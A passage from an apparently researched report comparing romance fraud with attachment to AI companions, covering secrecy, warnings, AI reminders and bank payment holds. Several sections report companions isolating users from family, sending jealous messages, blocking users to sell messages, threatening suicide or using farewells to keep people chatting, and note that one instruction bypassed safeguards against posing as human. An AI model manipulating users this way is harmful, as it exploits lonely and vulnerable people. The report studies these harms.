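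A user can also feel unable to leave even when the AI applies no pressure. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, suggest that AI relationships lack a natural endpoint, because the companion never moves away, grows old or loses interest. They quote a Replika user who felt negligent for creating something that depended on their attention, and who wanted to know how it could go on without them. The paper does not test its hypotheses, but the guilt it describes would explain why "just delete it" can be poor advice, since the user may hear it as a request to abandon someone.

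### Where the two courses match

The table compares features of the two kinds of relationship. The examples show that a feature can occur, not how common it is.

| Feature | Romance fraud | Relationship with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | Morning and evening chats become a routine | The AI answers at any hour, and one user's companion followed everything she said with a question |
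| Flattery | The fraudster seems to be a perfect match | One user could rely on her companion to take her side against her boyfriend |
| Disclosure | Victims share secrets they have never told anyone | Participants in the UK trial rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 |
| Isolation | The fraudster turns the victim against people who object | One companion suggested that a user's parents might not understand her, and promised to stay by her side |
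| Secrecy | The fraudster urges the victim to keep quiet | Users hide the relationship, often because they expect ridicule |
| Pressure on leaving | The fraudster returns to grooming, or threatens self-harm | The AI's replies may express guilt, curiosity or, in one case, a threat of suicide |

Secrecy is the biggest limit on what relatives and friends can do. For *Secret Soulmates*, Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026) surveyed young US adults who were dating, engaged or married, and found that 15% regularly used a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner. Of these users, 30% said their real partner knew nothing about it, and another 25% said their partner knew only part of it. More than two-thirds thought it important that their partner not learn the full extent. The institutes behind the survey promote marriage and family life. People with a human partner also have an obvious reason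 to hide a second romance, so the figures may not apply to single people.

AI users and fraud victims may also keep quiet for different reasons. A fraudster often asks for secrecy because an outsider could expose the fraud. Several Reddit members had found that telling people about their AI relationships went badly. One wrote that family members reacted "like I had lost my mind", and that people who had always been close suddenly seemed far away. In such cases, a relative's first reaction may determine whether the user raises the subject again. Users can also keep secrets from the AI. One woman in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* called her human boyfriend her "boy best friend" because her AI companion sent jealous messages when she mentioned him.

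### Where they differ

An AI companion rarely has a false identity to expose. One Reddit member wrote, "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him." Another regularly asked a companion about the code behind its answers and found that this openness made their feelings for it stronger. Telling such people that they are talking to a program only repeats what they already accept.

That knowledge is not always secure. In the UK trial, a month with relationship-seeking AI slightly increased people's belief that AI systems are conscious, although most still thought they were not. One user interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* asked her companion whether it would find her if it came into the real world. It said it would, and she concluded that it probably did love her. An outsider may therefore still find a specific false belief to question, such as that the companion suffers when the user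 is away.

Often there is also no demand for money. Without a payment, a bank has nothing to stop, the police may have no offence to investigate, and no one can measure the harm by adding up transfers. The user also never faces a new request for money, one of the moments when fraud victims begin to have doubts. Users can even cite the lack of demands in the companion's defence. "He will never abuse me, cheat on me, or take my money," one Reddit member wrote. Relatives have to rely on signs such as lost sleep or cancelled plans, which have many other possible causes.

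The benefits make it harder to decide whether to intervene. Fraud victims can also feel comforted, but the comfort is part of a plan to take their money, so stopping the payments is almost always right. Ending an AI relationship might remove support that the user can't easily replace. One Reddit member used an AI companion to help prevent suicide and self-harm, after opening up to people who then abandoned them. A chatbot may fail in a crisis, but taking it away without offering other help could be worse.

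Unlike a romance fraud, however, an AI relationship can be made safer without being ended. The user can spend less time with the companion, and the provider can make it less intense. Participants in the UK trial gradually came to like the relationship-avoiding versions more, which suggests that some users would accept a more reserved companion given time.

Another difference is that the company running an AI companion has access to the conversation, while a dating site cannot follow a romance fraud once it moves to an encrypted app. The company could notice a pattern that develops over months and change the AI's replies the same day. This does not help relatives or doctors unless the company acts or the user shares the chats.

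The provider's control also depends on the user staying. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) found that when model updates disrupt a relationship, users may write instructions to restore the companion's behaviour or move it to another AI platform. This is displacement, like a fraud victim going to a second bank after the first blocks a payment. A few members of the Reddit community used open models or models on their own computers. If the model runs on the user's own computer, no company can see the conversation or change it.

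### When the money comes back

Some of these differences disappear when a criminal uses an AI to run the relationship, because a bank again has a payment to question.

In a week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues, participants complied more often with the AI than with the human when asked on the seventh day to install a harmless app. They also sent the AI at least 70% of their messages. One participant said the conversations were "almost addictive".

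The comparison may overstate the AI's advantage. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not criminals with months of practice, and the human and AI partners recommended different apps. But the experiment could also understate what an AI can do today, because the models it used are now well behind the best available. A single instruction overcame the models' safeguards against posing as a human.

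Criminal groups use AI but still rely on people. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, for example to translate messages or draft replies, but none described a fully automated fraud. Trafficked workers were still cheaper than the software, and senior staff handled the final stage, in which the victim invests. In one operation of about 300 people, though, 87% of the staff found targets and built trust, mostly through scripted text conversations that an AI could take over.

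AI could make grooming longer by making conversation cheaper. Operators currently drop people who reply rarely or keep expressing doubts, because each conversation takes up a worker's time. An AI could continue with them for months at little cost. That could be dangerous, since Whitty's interviews suggest that longer grooming is more convincing. A video call doesn't reliably show that a partner is genuine, as the insiders reported routine use of face-swapping software for short "verification" calls. A bank's assessment of the payment may therefore be more useful than a friend's impression of the partner.

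Legitimate companion apps also take money, usually in much smaller amounts. The apps that De Freitas and colleagues studied mostly earned it from subscriptions, extra features or advertising. One woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* said her AI boyfriend would angrily block her when they argued. Winning him back quickly used up her free messages for the day, and then she had to pay for more. A Reddit member applied for a 13-hour shift to afford access to the older ChatGPT model their companion had run on.

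A bank's fraud checks are unlikely to pick up either case. The payment goes to a real company for a service that the customer receives, and the amount may be no larger than a television subscription. Someone who shares a bank statement with the user might notice the payment, but the amount alone is weak evidence of harm, and the working hours are better evidence. A regulator could look at how the app sells its messages, as the US Federal Trade Commission did with the dating company Match Group. After the company used fake expressions of interest to sell subscriptions, an order restricted its deceptive advertising and required it to make cancellation simpler.

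An AI companion with access to a user's accounts could make payments itself. It could buy something because the user had asked for it, had agreed to its suggestion, or had given it general permission to spend, and a bank might see the same authorised payment in all three cases. Asking the customer about the payment could work better than it does in romance fraud, because a customer who didn't know about a purchase has no reason to lie. It would work less well if the companion also answered the customer's messages, since the bank might then be questioning the AI.

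The agent's provider could see both the conversation and the purchase, which neither a bank nor a dating site can normally do. It could require the user to approve each payment, or delay a large one that followed an emotional appeal. It is still unclear how much attachment would increase spending. Neither four-week trial let the AI spend money, and the strongest test of obedience in the romance-baiting experiment was whether participants would install a free app.

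## Why do people reject warnings, and which warnings work?

People reject warnings about a relationship for at least four reasons. They may not realise the warning applies to them, someone may have coached them to expect it, or accepting it may bring more shame or loss than they can face. They may also largely believe the warning and carry on anyway. These reasons overlap, and a person can move between them within a week, but they call for different responses. For example, better information can help someone who doesn't know they are at risk, but does much less for someone who does.

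### Not knowing that the warning applies

For *The Psychology of Scams*, a report by the British consumer organisation Which?, researchers interviewed 20 victims of APP fraud in the summer of 2022, choosing five each from romance, investment, purchase and impersonation scams. One of them, Susan, received a message from a fraudster who posed as her daughter and claimed to have a new phone and an overdue loan. Susan was caring for her father, who had recently come out of hospital, and felt she couldn't look into the request properly. She recalled a bank cashier asking whether she was sure it was genuine. She was sure, because she thought she was helping her daughter, and she lost £2,200.

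The cashier asked a sensible question, but Susan had to work out for herself that it applied to her. Romance fraud victims have to do the same with warnings. They can know that fraudsters use dating sites and still not connect this with the kind person who asks about their day.

### Coaching

Another victim, Ruth, lost £9,000 to a caller who claimed to be from her bank's fraud department. He described each screen of her banking app before it appeared and told her what to press. When the fraud warning was due, he told her they needed to override it. Each correct prediction probably made him more believable, so the warning may have helped him.

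Aliyah's fraudster, who also posed as her bank, said he would remove the warning before her next instalment. No warning appeared, because her bank didn't show one for repeat payments to the same person, but she took this as proof that he controlled her account. Bella thought she was investing, and her fraudster told her to keep the words "coin" and "crypto" out of the payment description because, he said, some countries restrict cryptocurrency trading.

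None of these three was a victim of romance fraud, but romance fraudsters also prepare their victims, for example by talking about scams, as in the messages Carter analysed. Any fraudster with an account at the same bank can read its standard warnings in advance. An unexpected question from bank staff is harder to prepare for, although some customers mislead staff too.

### Shame and loss

Sherri Tyson, an American widow, lost $350,000 to a supposed diamond magnate called Gerald, whom she met online in 2018. Her daughter, the journalist April Helm, showed her evidence that he was lying, asked relatives to step in and arranged a visit from federal law enforcement. Helm had never seen her mother so happy, and none of these efforts worked, she says in *It Can Be Agony When a Loved One Is a Scam Victim*, an article from AARP, the US organisation for older people.

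The social psychologist Anthony Pratkanis describes a "rationalization trap" that may catch romance fraud victims who think of themselves as capable. When they discover something that suggests a criminal has fooled them, admitting it means facing shame and depression. They can instead explain it away and keep both their good opinion of themselves and the joy of the relationship. Pratkanis regards this as subconscious self-protection.

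More evidence can make this trap worse. Each new proof that Gerald was fake was also proof to Tyson that she had been foolish and that her happiness was about to end. Money already spent also makes the fraud harder to admit, because victims would have to write off everything they had paid. Marti DeLiema, a gerontologist who studies scams, points to the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people continue with something because they have already invested so much in it.

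Shame can also keep a victim from hearing a warning at all. Francesca, a romance fraud victim in the Which? interviews, hid the relationship from her family because she expected her son to say she wasn't that desperate. She thought that would have made her wonder whether she was desperate.

### Knowing and continuing

Jean Booth was 43 and recently divorced when "Donnie", who claimed to be a paratrooper, wrote to her on the dating site Match in January 2025. Over 237 days she sent him more than $90,000. In the Associated Press report *‘I want to cry, I want to vomit’*, Linderman (2026) reconstructs the fraud from over 10,000 messages and a year of interviews. Unlike most victims' accounts, the report therefore includes much of what Booth wrote at the time.

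| When, in 2025 | What Jean had learned | What she did |
|---|---|---|
| First weeks | Scammers were common online, and a friend's background check found almost no trace of Donnie | Felt relieved, because he had said that special operations required secrecy |
| Mid-February | His first request for money matched the warnings she had heard | Confronted him, then apologised and sent $7,800 |
| March | Her sisters and friends thought he was a scammer, and she knew they could be right | Began avoiding them, agreed to send $3,500 and later sent $7,600 |
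| Early April | He hadn't come home on 1 April as promised | Sent $3,000 |
| Around 23 April | Another woman said scammers often used his photos, and a paid image search found them on a married couple's pages | Asked for a time-stamped photo, then sent about $9,000 without getting one |
| 26 April | A woman at an address he had once given her also thought he was her boyfriend | Sent him an angry message but didn't block him |
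| May and June | Members of a support group for victims told stories like hers | Reported him to the police, kept texting him goodnight and sent $5,000 |
| August | He had failed to arrive yet again | Sent a last $5,000 |

Jean was already suspicious in February, before her first payment, when she texted Donnie that "part of me knew the whole time". She had sent him about $27,000 when she found the photographs online, and she sent roughly 70% of the total afterwards.

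But from February onwards she still half believed Donnie, who had an explanation for each discovery, for instance that someone had stolen his photos. She also had more and more to lose by disbelieving him. By late April she was about to become homeless, and she had not looked for anywhere to live because he had asked her to move into his house. Shame and loss therefore played a part in her case, as well as what she knew. The relationship faded only when Donnie began to pull away.

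Soon afterwards, another man who wrote to her admitted that he was a Nigerian posing as an Englishman. They kept talking, and two old friends warned her that this looked like another scam. "Sometimes it's just nice to have someone say you're beautiful," she told them. In October she sent him $400. Exposing his false identity could not have protected her, because he had already confessed to it.

We can't tell from one case how common this is. Linderman reports that victims often realise they are being lied to long before they end contact, but gives no figure. Ally Armeson, who runs the support organisation FightCybercrime.org and has worked with 880 victims, compares their position to being in a desert prison, where they can see the bars but life outside seems worse.

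### Dissonance and reactance

Cognitive dissonance is often used to explain why people resist warnings. If the discomfort of dissonance leads victims to dismiss their doubts, each payment should make warnings harder to accept, because the victim has more to explain away.

The theory is well established in psychology, but the evidence that it explains the behaviour of fraud victims is weaker. Whitty and Which? both used it to interpret what victims remembered. Neither measured the discomfort or tested whether people who had paid more were harder to persuade. Which? was also campaigning for banks to refund victims, which gave it a reason to stress how little the victims could have done. Jean's messages fit the theory only partly, because she voiced her doubts for months and paid while she still had them. Sunk costs, hope or fear of being alone could explain her payments just as well.

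Reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm described in 1966, is the urge to restore a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. Because of it, telling a victim to "stop talking to him" may make the victim cling to the relationship more tightly. Jean began avoiding the friends and sisters who told her to stop, and she told Donnie, "I choose you." But Donnie had already turned her against them by saying they were the same people who had supported her unhappy marriage, so his manipulation alone could explain the change.

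The evidence for reactance in fraud victims seems to rest on stories like these. A direct test would present the same facts to some people as an order and to others as a question, then compare what they did next. Until someone runs that test, relatives have reason to avoid giving orders, but not enough evidence to assume that an order would backfire.

### Do warnings change what people do?

Some studies of warnings measure what people say they would do, others measure what people do in a simulation, and a few measure real losses. A warning can improve people's answers to a questionnaire without reducing their losses.

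In *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda (2024) used real fraud cases to test a warning from the Danish bank Spar Nord. In September 2020, the bank sent customers over 40 a message through its online banking portal, warning them about callers posing as the police, the tax authorities or the bank, and telling them not to reveal their login codes. The researchers compared 247 fraud victims with 1,200 other customers over the six months before and after the message. They found no significant effect, whether they compared changes in fraud between customers who did and didn't receive the message or compared customers on either side of the age limit.

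The message was relevant to most of the frauds, since 149 of the 247 victims had lost login details to someone on the phone. Many customers may not have noticed the message. But the study can't rule out a modest benefit, because the comparison around the age limit included only 37 victims. It also provides very little evidence about romance fraud, which accounted for 11 cases.

Personal warnings have done better. Jensen and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment by the AARP Foundation in which volunteers telephoned people on fraudsters' call lists. Of the 119 people they reached, they warned some about telemarketing fraud and asked the others about television programmes. Within five days, another caller tried a fraudulent sales pitch on them. Those who had heard the warning were significantly less likely to fall for it.

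Scheibe and colleagues used a similar method in 2014 with 895 past fraud victims, and also varied how specific the warning was. Volunteers warned some people about the type of fraud they would later face and others about a different type. Both warnings helped when the fake fraudster called two or four weeks later. The specific warning led more people to refuse outright, rather than just sound sceptical, but unlike the warning about a different fraud, it seemed to wear off. A specific warning may therefore work best shortly before the danger, which in romance fraud often means before the first request for money.

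Both telephone experiments provide much better evidence than a questionnaire because participants responded to a call they had no reason to think was a test. But the caller was a stranger with a sales pitch, and it is easier to refuse a stranger than someone you hope to marry.

Burke and colleagues (2022), by contrast, measured stated interest. They showed a short video or text about investment fraud to some of 2,600 Americans, then asked all of them to consider three investments, two of which had signs of fraud. The warnings reduced interest in the fraudulent ones. The effect faded, but in a follow-up experiment it lasted at least six months if people received a reminder after three months. The experiments did not test whether people would turn down a real investment or a person they trusted.

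*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) reports the most detailed test of warnings at the moment of payment. Almost 9,000 UK adults handled three payment requests in a simulated banking app, for a kitchen, a laptop and a tax bill. One request was fraudulent and contained clues to the fraud. Participants had an incentive to make the genuine payments and avoid the fraudulent one. The researchers randomly assigned them to eight versions of the app, which differed in whether they emphasised the possible loss, reserved warnings for risky payments, and added prominent buttons to cancel the payment, save it for later or call the bank.

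| Version of the app | Made the fraudulent payment | Effect on genuine payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary warnings | 22% | 57% completed |
| Ordinary warnings plus messages about loss | About 18% | – |
| Warnings for risky payments only | No significant change | Up 8 percentage points |
| Ordinary warnings plus buttons | About 10% | Down about 14 percentage points |
| Warnings for risky payments plus buttons | 4% | Down 7 percentage points, to 50% |

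The buttons therefore had a much larger effect than the wording. Messages about loss did not change how people responded to the fake tax bill, perhaps because people feared the tax authority more than losing money. These messages had stopped working by the third task, while the buttons remained effective. Akesson and colleagues suggest that some people distrust a request but need an easy way out, and that a delay removes the time pressure fraudsters rely on.

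The buttons also put people off genuine payments, a drawback that looks small in the experiment because a third of the payments were fraudulent. If only one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent and the effects stayed the same, the best version would stop nearly 400 genuine payments for each fraud it prevented. The true number is probably lower, because the researchers told participants in advance that some requests might be fraudulent, which may have made them unusually suspicious. Still, a bank would have to choose carefully which payments to question.

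The experiment didn't include romance fraud, and Jean's case suggests why a delay might help less with it. She cried for two days before making her first payment, while Donnie berated her for doubting him and demanded an apology. She had time to think during the delay, but Donnie used it to pressure her. A pause is probably more useful if the victim spends some of it talking to someone else.

### Reminders that the user is talking to an AI

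The most common warning about AI companions is a notice that the user is talking to a machine. New York and California, for example, require chatbots to give these notices. The notices address only the first of the four reasons people reject warnings, which is that they don't know the warning applies to them, and most users already know they are talking to a machine.

Knowing that a companion is artificial does not prevent attachment. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied teenagers' over-reliance on companion chatbots and found that users who knew this still felt guilt, obligation and grief. Huang and colleagues likewise found that people attached emotional significance to conversations they knew were with a machine. Such users are in some ways like Jean after the man admitted his deception.

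The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminding users a chatbot isn't human might do harm, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Someone who feels that only the chatbot supports them may feel even more alone when reminded that it isn't human. Users who get comfort from a companion chatbot can already be sad that it isn't a person, and a reminder could bring that sadness back at a bad moment.

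They also suggest that reminders could strengthen attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because they believe a machine won't judge them or gossip, and confiding in someone tends to make us feel closer to them. WUWM (2026) reports that users also risk revealing intimate details without the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer.

The most serious risk the paper raises is that a reminder could prompt suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the companion in its own reality. It cites a final message in which a young person who died by suicide expressed this wish. The message is a reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show that a reminder caused the wish or would have made it worse. The paper argues from related research and did not test reminders.

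There is also a good case for telling users that chatbots are not real. Some don't know this, according to researchers quoted in UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), who think reminders within the chat could help. The case is strongest for young children, who can't reliably tell AI from real people, according to a 2026 Common Sense Media assessment of AI toys cited in ConnectSafely's *AI Isn’t Human, But It Can Feel as Though It Is*. For adults, a notice could instead correct a narrower false belief, such as that the companion suffers when the user leaves.

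Experiments on first meetings provide some support for labels. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had students exchange answers to questions with an unfamiliar partner for 15 minutes. A person or an AI had written the partner's answers in advance. To test labels, they told 334 students, sometimes falsely, that the partner was a human or an AI, then had them discuss increasingly personal topics.

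Participants who thought they were talking to an AI ended with an average closeness score of 3.72, compared with 4.17 for those who thought their partner was human. This difference is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Closeness still rose during the conversation with the AI label, by about 1.0 point, compared with 1.2 with the human label.

The study by Kleinert and colleagues partly tests the worry that people confide more when told they are talking to an AI. Students did not open up more to a partner labelled as an AI. Their answers were slightly shorter, with almost the same share of words about themselves, their emotions and other people. But they saw a single label at a first meeting, and the study excluded people with mental health problems. The isolated, attached users whom Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about might react differently to a notice that interrupts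 them every few hours.

The conversation around a reminder may matter as well. *10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot* (Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on closeness with chatbots, found that the perceived quality and human-likeness of the responses shaped people's reactions. A notice takes a few seconds to read, and the companion's next affectionate message may come right after it. A companion that stays in character and tells the user to ignore the notice has much the same effect as Ruth's caller, even though nobody planned it.

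Timing could therefore make a large difference. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may do less harm during less emotionally intense conversations, and they want researchers to find out when a system should pause the reminders. A sensible trial would randomly assign regular users of AI companions to different wordings and timings, then track their distress and dependence for several months. It should also record what users do, such as whether they log off or contact a friend, because someone can agree with a reminder and keep chatting.

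Providers could also tell users something they don't already know. In the four-week UK trial, some people came to want the AI more while enjoying it less, and providers could use a notice to ask users whether this has happened to them. The payment experiment suggests adding an easy way to act on the answer. A companion app might have a button that ends the conversation for the evening without a farewell message from the AI, since some companions use the goodbye to keep people talking.

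## What happens when banks and platforms interrupt a romance fraud?

A customer can read a warning and still pay, but a bank can also hold the money while it asks questions. This makes it one of the few third parties that can stop a payment the victim wants to make. A hold lasts only days, though, and the fraudster may have had months to win the victim's trust, so much depends on what the bank's staff say during the hold.

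### From alert to decision

An interruption usually starts when the bank's monitoring software flags a payment. The bank holds the payment, contacts the customer, and then releases or refuses it. If staff are still worried, they may call the police or limit what the customer can do with the account.

The software often misses romance fraud because each payment looks ordinary. In 2025, British victims made an average of 9.7 payments per case, more than in any other type of APP fraud, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). The average payment was about £640, compared with roughly £3,900 in investment fraud. Once a bank's system treats the recipient as trusted, it also becomes less likely to flag later payments, as the FCA's *Combating romance fraud* (2025) points out.

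Banks can detect romance fraud better by combining several signs. The FCA gives the example of a customer who spends money on dating sites, receives a loan and promptly sends it to a money transfer service. Sometimes a bank finds the fraud by accident. One firm investigated a login from a new device because it suspected that a thief had taken over the account, and found a romance fraud instead.

Since October 2024, British banks have had more time to investigate suspicious transfers. Under rules set out in the FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), they can hold a transfer until the end of the fourth business day after the customer orders it. If a customer orders a transfer on a Monday, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish reasonable grounds for suspecting that someone else has deceived the customer. It must then release or refuse the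 payment by the end of Friday. An unusual payment alone does not justify a hold, because even people with predictable habits occasionally make one. The power covers only sterling transfers within the UK, so it does not apply to money sent directly to a fraudster abroad.

The bank may use the hold only to find out whether it should make the payment, for example by contacting the customer, the police or the recipient's bank. It must tell the customer about the delay and the reason for it by the end of the next business day. It must also cover any interest or late fees the delay causes, and release the money as soon as it is satisfied that the payment should go ahead.

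These rules give the bank more time but no new right to refuse a payment. When the FCA consulted on them, some respondents asked what to do if a bank was still suspicious after four days but had found no further evidence. The FCA replied that the existing conditions for refusing a payment still applied. Respondents also worried that a customer whose payment was refused would go to another bank. Under the final guidance, staff can use the hold to talk the customer out of paying by any route.

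### Sixty frauds that succeeded

The FCA examined 60 confirmed romance frauds at six banks and payment firms, with losses ranging from £100 to £428,249. Its review describes in detail what happens inside a bank, but we can't use it to estimate how often interruption works, because it includes only cases that ended in a loss and leaves out frauds that banks stopped in time.

The same problem affects the finding that customers hid the true reason for a payment in 42% of cases, or about 25 of the 60. Banks can stop a fraud more easily when the customer answers honestly, so concealment is probably less common among all the customers they question. Some of those who misled their bank said they had met the fraudster in person, and one produced forged documents. A few victims in the review, however, really had met the fraudster.

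The cases in the table show how the outcome could vary at each step.

| Step | A case where it helped | A case where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A customer tried to make five fairly small payments to one new recipient in a day, and the system held the last two | The bank missed six payments abroad, totalling over £131,000, by a customer with no history of such transfers |
| Conversation | Staff shared real stories of romance fraud and called back later, when the customer confirmed having suspicions | A customer sent £190,000 abroad in 15 visits or payments at a branch, supposedly to buy property, and staff asked for no documents |
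| Follow-up | One firm called a victim 11 times over six weeks | A victim expressed suicidal thoughts, and the firm did not take appropriate steps to protect them |
| Account limits | Firms capped daily transfers or stopped customers adding new recipients | Some victims opened accounts elsewhere, including at firms the fraudster chose |

One firm relied heavily on standard scripts in its chat service, and nearly all of its cases in the review involved missed opportunities and poor outcomes. Customers can often answer a scripted question without raising suspicion. Susan, from the Which? interviews, only had to tell the cashier that she was sure.

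Open questions are not so easy to answer. Staff can ask how the couple met, or why a successful engineer needs the money sent through a stranger's account, and then follow up on anything that doesn't fit. The FCA found that in the cases where this worked, staff had questioned customers thoughtfully and adapted what they said to the situation. Some staff also checked the story with the customer, who then didn't have to take the bank's word for it. These staff suggested reverse image searches and helped with online checks, which disproved some of the fraudsters' claims.

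We can't tell how much these methods helped, because the FCA did not compare similar customers who were treated differently, and staff may have got further with people who already had doubts. All of these customers had already lost some money, so the conversations prevented only further losses. Even proof doesn't persuade everyone. Jean Booth kept paying after an image search had exposed her supposed partner. A check during a payment hold may work better, because the money can't leave while the doubt is fresh.

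Asking questions is also useless if nobody acts on the answers. The customer who wanted to send cryptocurrency to a "partner" in Iraq showed staff screenshots of the conversations. Staff spoke to this customer four times and failed to recognise the fraud each time. The bank that overlooked 403 payments in a year never noticed the pattern, so it had no reason to question the customer.

Checking the facts together with the user would usually uncover less with an AI companion than in a romance fraud, but open questions would still be useful. An outsider can ask how the relationship has affected the user's sleep, money or friendships without having to prove that anyone lied.

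### After the first fraud

In nine of the 60 cases (15%), the customer had already been a victim of fraud while with the same firm. Some of the FCA's better examples therefore concern what a bank did after a fraud. For two months, one firm carried out weekly reviews of the account of a customer who had recently divorced and was supporting a child through cancer treatment. Other firms arranged regular calls or put a marker on the account so that staff would know about the earlier fraud.

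When firms were seriously worried, they temporarily restricted the customer's account. Some blocked online banking, so the customer had to phone to make a payment. This gives the firm a chance to intervene before each payment, but it also makes ordinary payments such as rent harder.

After every other attempt to break a fraudster's hold on a victim had failed, one firm considered whether closing the victim's account would cause further harm, then closed it. Closure stops payments from that account, but the customer also loses a bank that knows their history. If they open an account elsewhere, the new bank has no reason to be suspicious unless the firms share information. The FCA mentions one service, Cifas APP Victim Check, that may help firms share data about known victims.

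Borrowing is another sign that banks could use. In a quarter of the cases, the fraudster pushed the victim into raising money by taking out loans, borrowing from friends and family or selling assets. A bank may see the loan arriving and the money leaving, even if the customer says nothing about the relationship.

### Refunds and the bank's incentives

British banks now have a direct financial reason to stop these payments. Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to refund eligible victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost equally. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (Frontier Economics, 2026) examined the rule's first year and was commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which introduced the rule.

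A firm can refuse a refund if the customer was not careful enough, for example because they ignored a relevant warning, although this exception may not apply to vulnerable customers. Firms rejected about 3% of claims by value on this ground. The rule also does not cover international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or most payments between a customer's own accounts, so many victims of romance baiting will get no refund under it.

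Victims must also claim within 13 months of the payment, which could exclude the early payments in a long relationship. Even so, victims of romance fraud got back 67% of their reported losses in 2025, according to UK Finance.

Frontier Economics found that the value of APP fraud sent through Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers, was about 21%, or £73 million, lower in the year after the rule began than in 2023. Fraud generally fell most at the firms that had the highest rates beforehand, which suggests the new liability had an effect. But the rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

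The result is much less clear for romance fraud, and neither Frontier Economics' analysis nor UK Finance's figures show whether the rule reduced it. To compare the two periods fairly, Frontier Economics counted only frauds that victims reported within six months, so its count leaves out victims who still believed in the relationship at that point. UK Finance's figures, by contrast, show losses to romance fraud rising by 23% to a record £39.2 million in 2025. But UK Finance counts a fraud when the bank closes the case, so some of those losses date from before the rule.

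Some of the fraud may have moved to international payments and cryptocurrency exchanges. Reported losses from international APP fraud rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and estimated losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from £59 million to £153 million. Frontier Economics could not determine how much of this increase the refund rule caused, since cryptocurrency fraud was already growing. Some firms also reported that fraudsters responded to tighter controls on large payments by having victims send several smaller ones.

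### What holds cost other customers

Under the refund rule, a bank that lets a fraud through may have to pay half of the refund, but if it delays a genuine payment, it normally owes the customer only the interest and charges. We expect banks to hold more payments as a result, and one firm told Frontier Economics that it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before".

Nobody has published good figures on how many of these holds were false alarms. Firms did not give Frontier Economics comparable data on how often they held payments, how often they were wrong or how many genuine payments they delayed, so its evaluation relies on interviews for this question. Several firms expected false alarms to fall as their systems improved, and some customers who had complained about questions later appreciated them. But a consumer organisation described a woman with very limited mobility who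 relied on online banking, and warned that frozen accounts can seriously harm people like her.

Much of the missing information should already exist. The FCA expects firms to record the grounds for each delay, its length, the amount, whether the firm eventually made the payment and whether the customer seemed vulnerable. If firms published these records for suspected romance fraud, we could see how many customers abandoned the payment and how many went ahead. To count false alarms, someone would also have to check several months later whether the released payments were genuine.

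### When the bank calls the police

If branch staff are still worried after talking to a customer, they can use the Banking Protocol, a British scheme under which they call the police and officers come to the branch. Surrey Police say staff learn to recognise signs that a customer is under pressure or being coached by a criminal. Banks first ask telephone and online customers to visit a branch. If a customer can't, for example because of a disability, the police may visit them at home, according to Credit Connect's *Banking Protocol scheme stops £202m of fraud*.

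The table combines UK Finance's figures with earlier ones from Credit Connect and from Credit Connect's *£55m of fraud prevented by rapid response scheme*.

| Period | Calls to police | Fraud prevented | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10,072 | £60.7 million | 162 |
| 2022 | 11,643 | £55.5 million | 197 |
| 2025 | 12,034 | £58.8 million | 136 |
| From the 2016 launch to the end of 2025 | Over 81,000 | £433 million | 1,662 |

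In 2025, the scheme prevented about £4,900 of fraud per call and led to one arrest for every 88 calls. These figures cover every type of fraud, and a police visit works much better against some types than others. UK Finance describes two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 and came back to the branch because the company wanted another £15,000. Officers arrested the roofers, who had followed the customers in a van and were waiting outside. A romance fraudster is rarely nearby, so officers can usually do no more than talk to the victim, who may think they are interfering in a private relationship.

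The totals don't record whether someone who kept their money that afternoon sent it the following week. For romance fraud, the useful measure would be how much the victim lost over the next few months, through any bank. Firms also told the FCA that the Protocol does not always work when the customer is still under the fraudster's influence. In Singapore, police can order banks to restrict the account of someone who is likely to keep paying a scammer.

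### Training the staff

The best evidence that trained staff stop more losses comes from a 2018 pilot of BankSafe, an online course that AARP created for employees of US banks and credit unions. Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology compared employees who took the course with a control group over six months. The pilot covered 1,816 employees in nearly 500 branches, according to AARP.

The trained employees saved customers an average of $865 each, compared with $70 in the other group (AARP, 2019). They also reported more than four times as many suspected incidents and were more likely to ask questions when they noticed a warning sign. According to Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report*, the course focuses on prevention, not just on recognising and reporting exploitation. This fits the FCA's finding that some British staff had the information but did not act on it.

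A twelvefold difference is large enough to take seriously, but it may overstate the effect of the course. AARP made the training and co-published the results. Trained staff may also have become better at recording the money they saved, and the branches that took the course may have been keener to begin with. AARP has since published larger estimates of the total savings, but it bases these partly on the same study, so they don't confirm it independently.

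The pilot measured financial exploitation of every kind, including theft by relatives. An older customer whose nephew is emptying the account may be relieved when a cashier asks about it, whereas someone in love with a fraudster may have prepared a false explanation. We can't assume that the training would save as much money in romance fraud. Researchers could test this by randomly choosing which branches receive the training, then following customers for a year after staff question them.

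### Longer holds and trusted contacts in the United States

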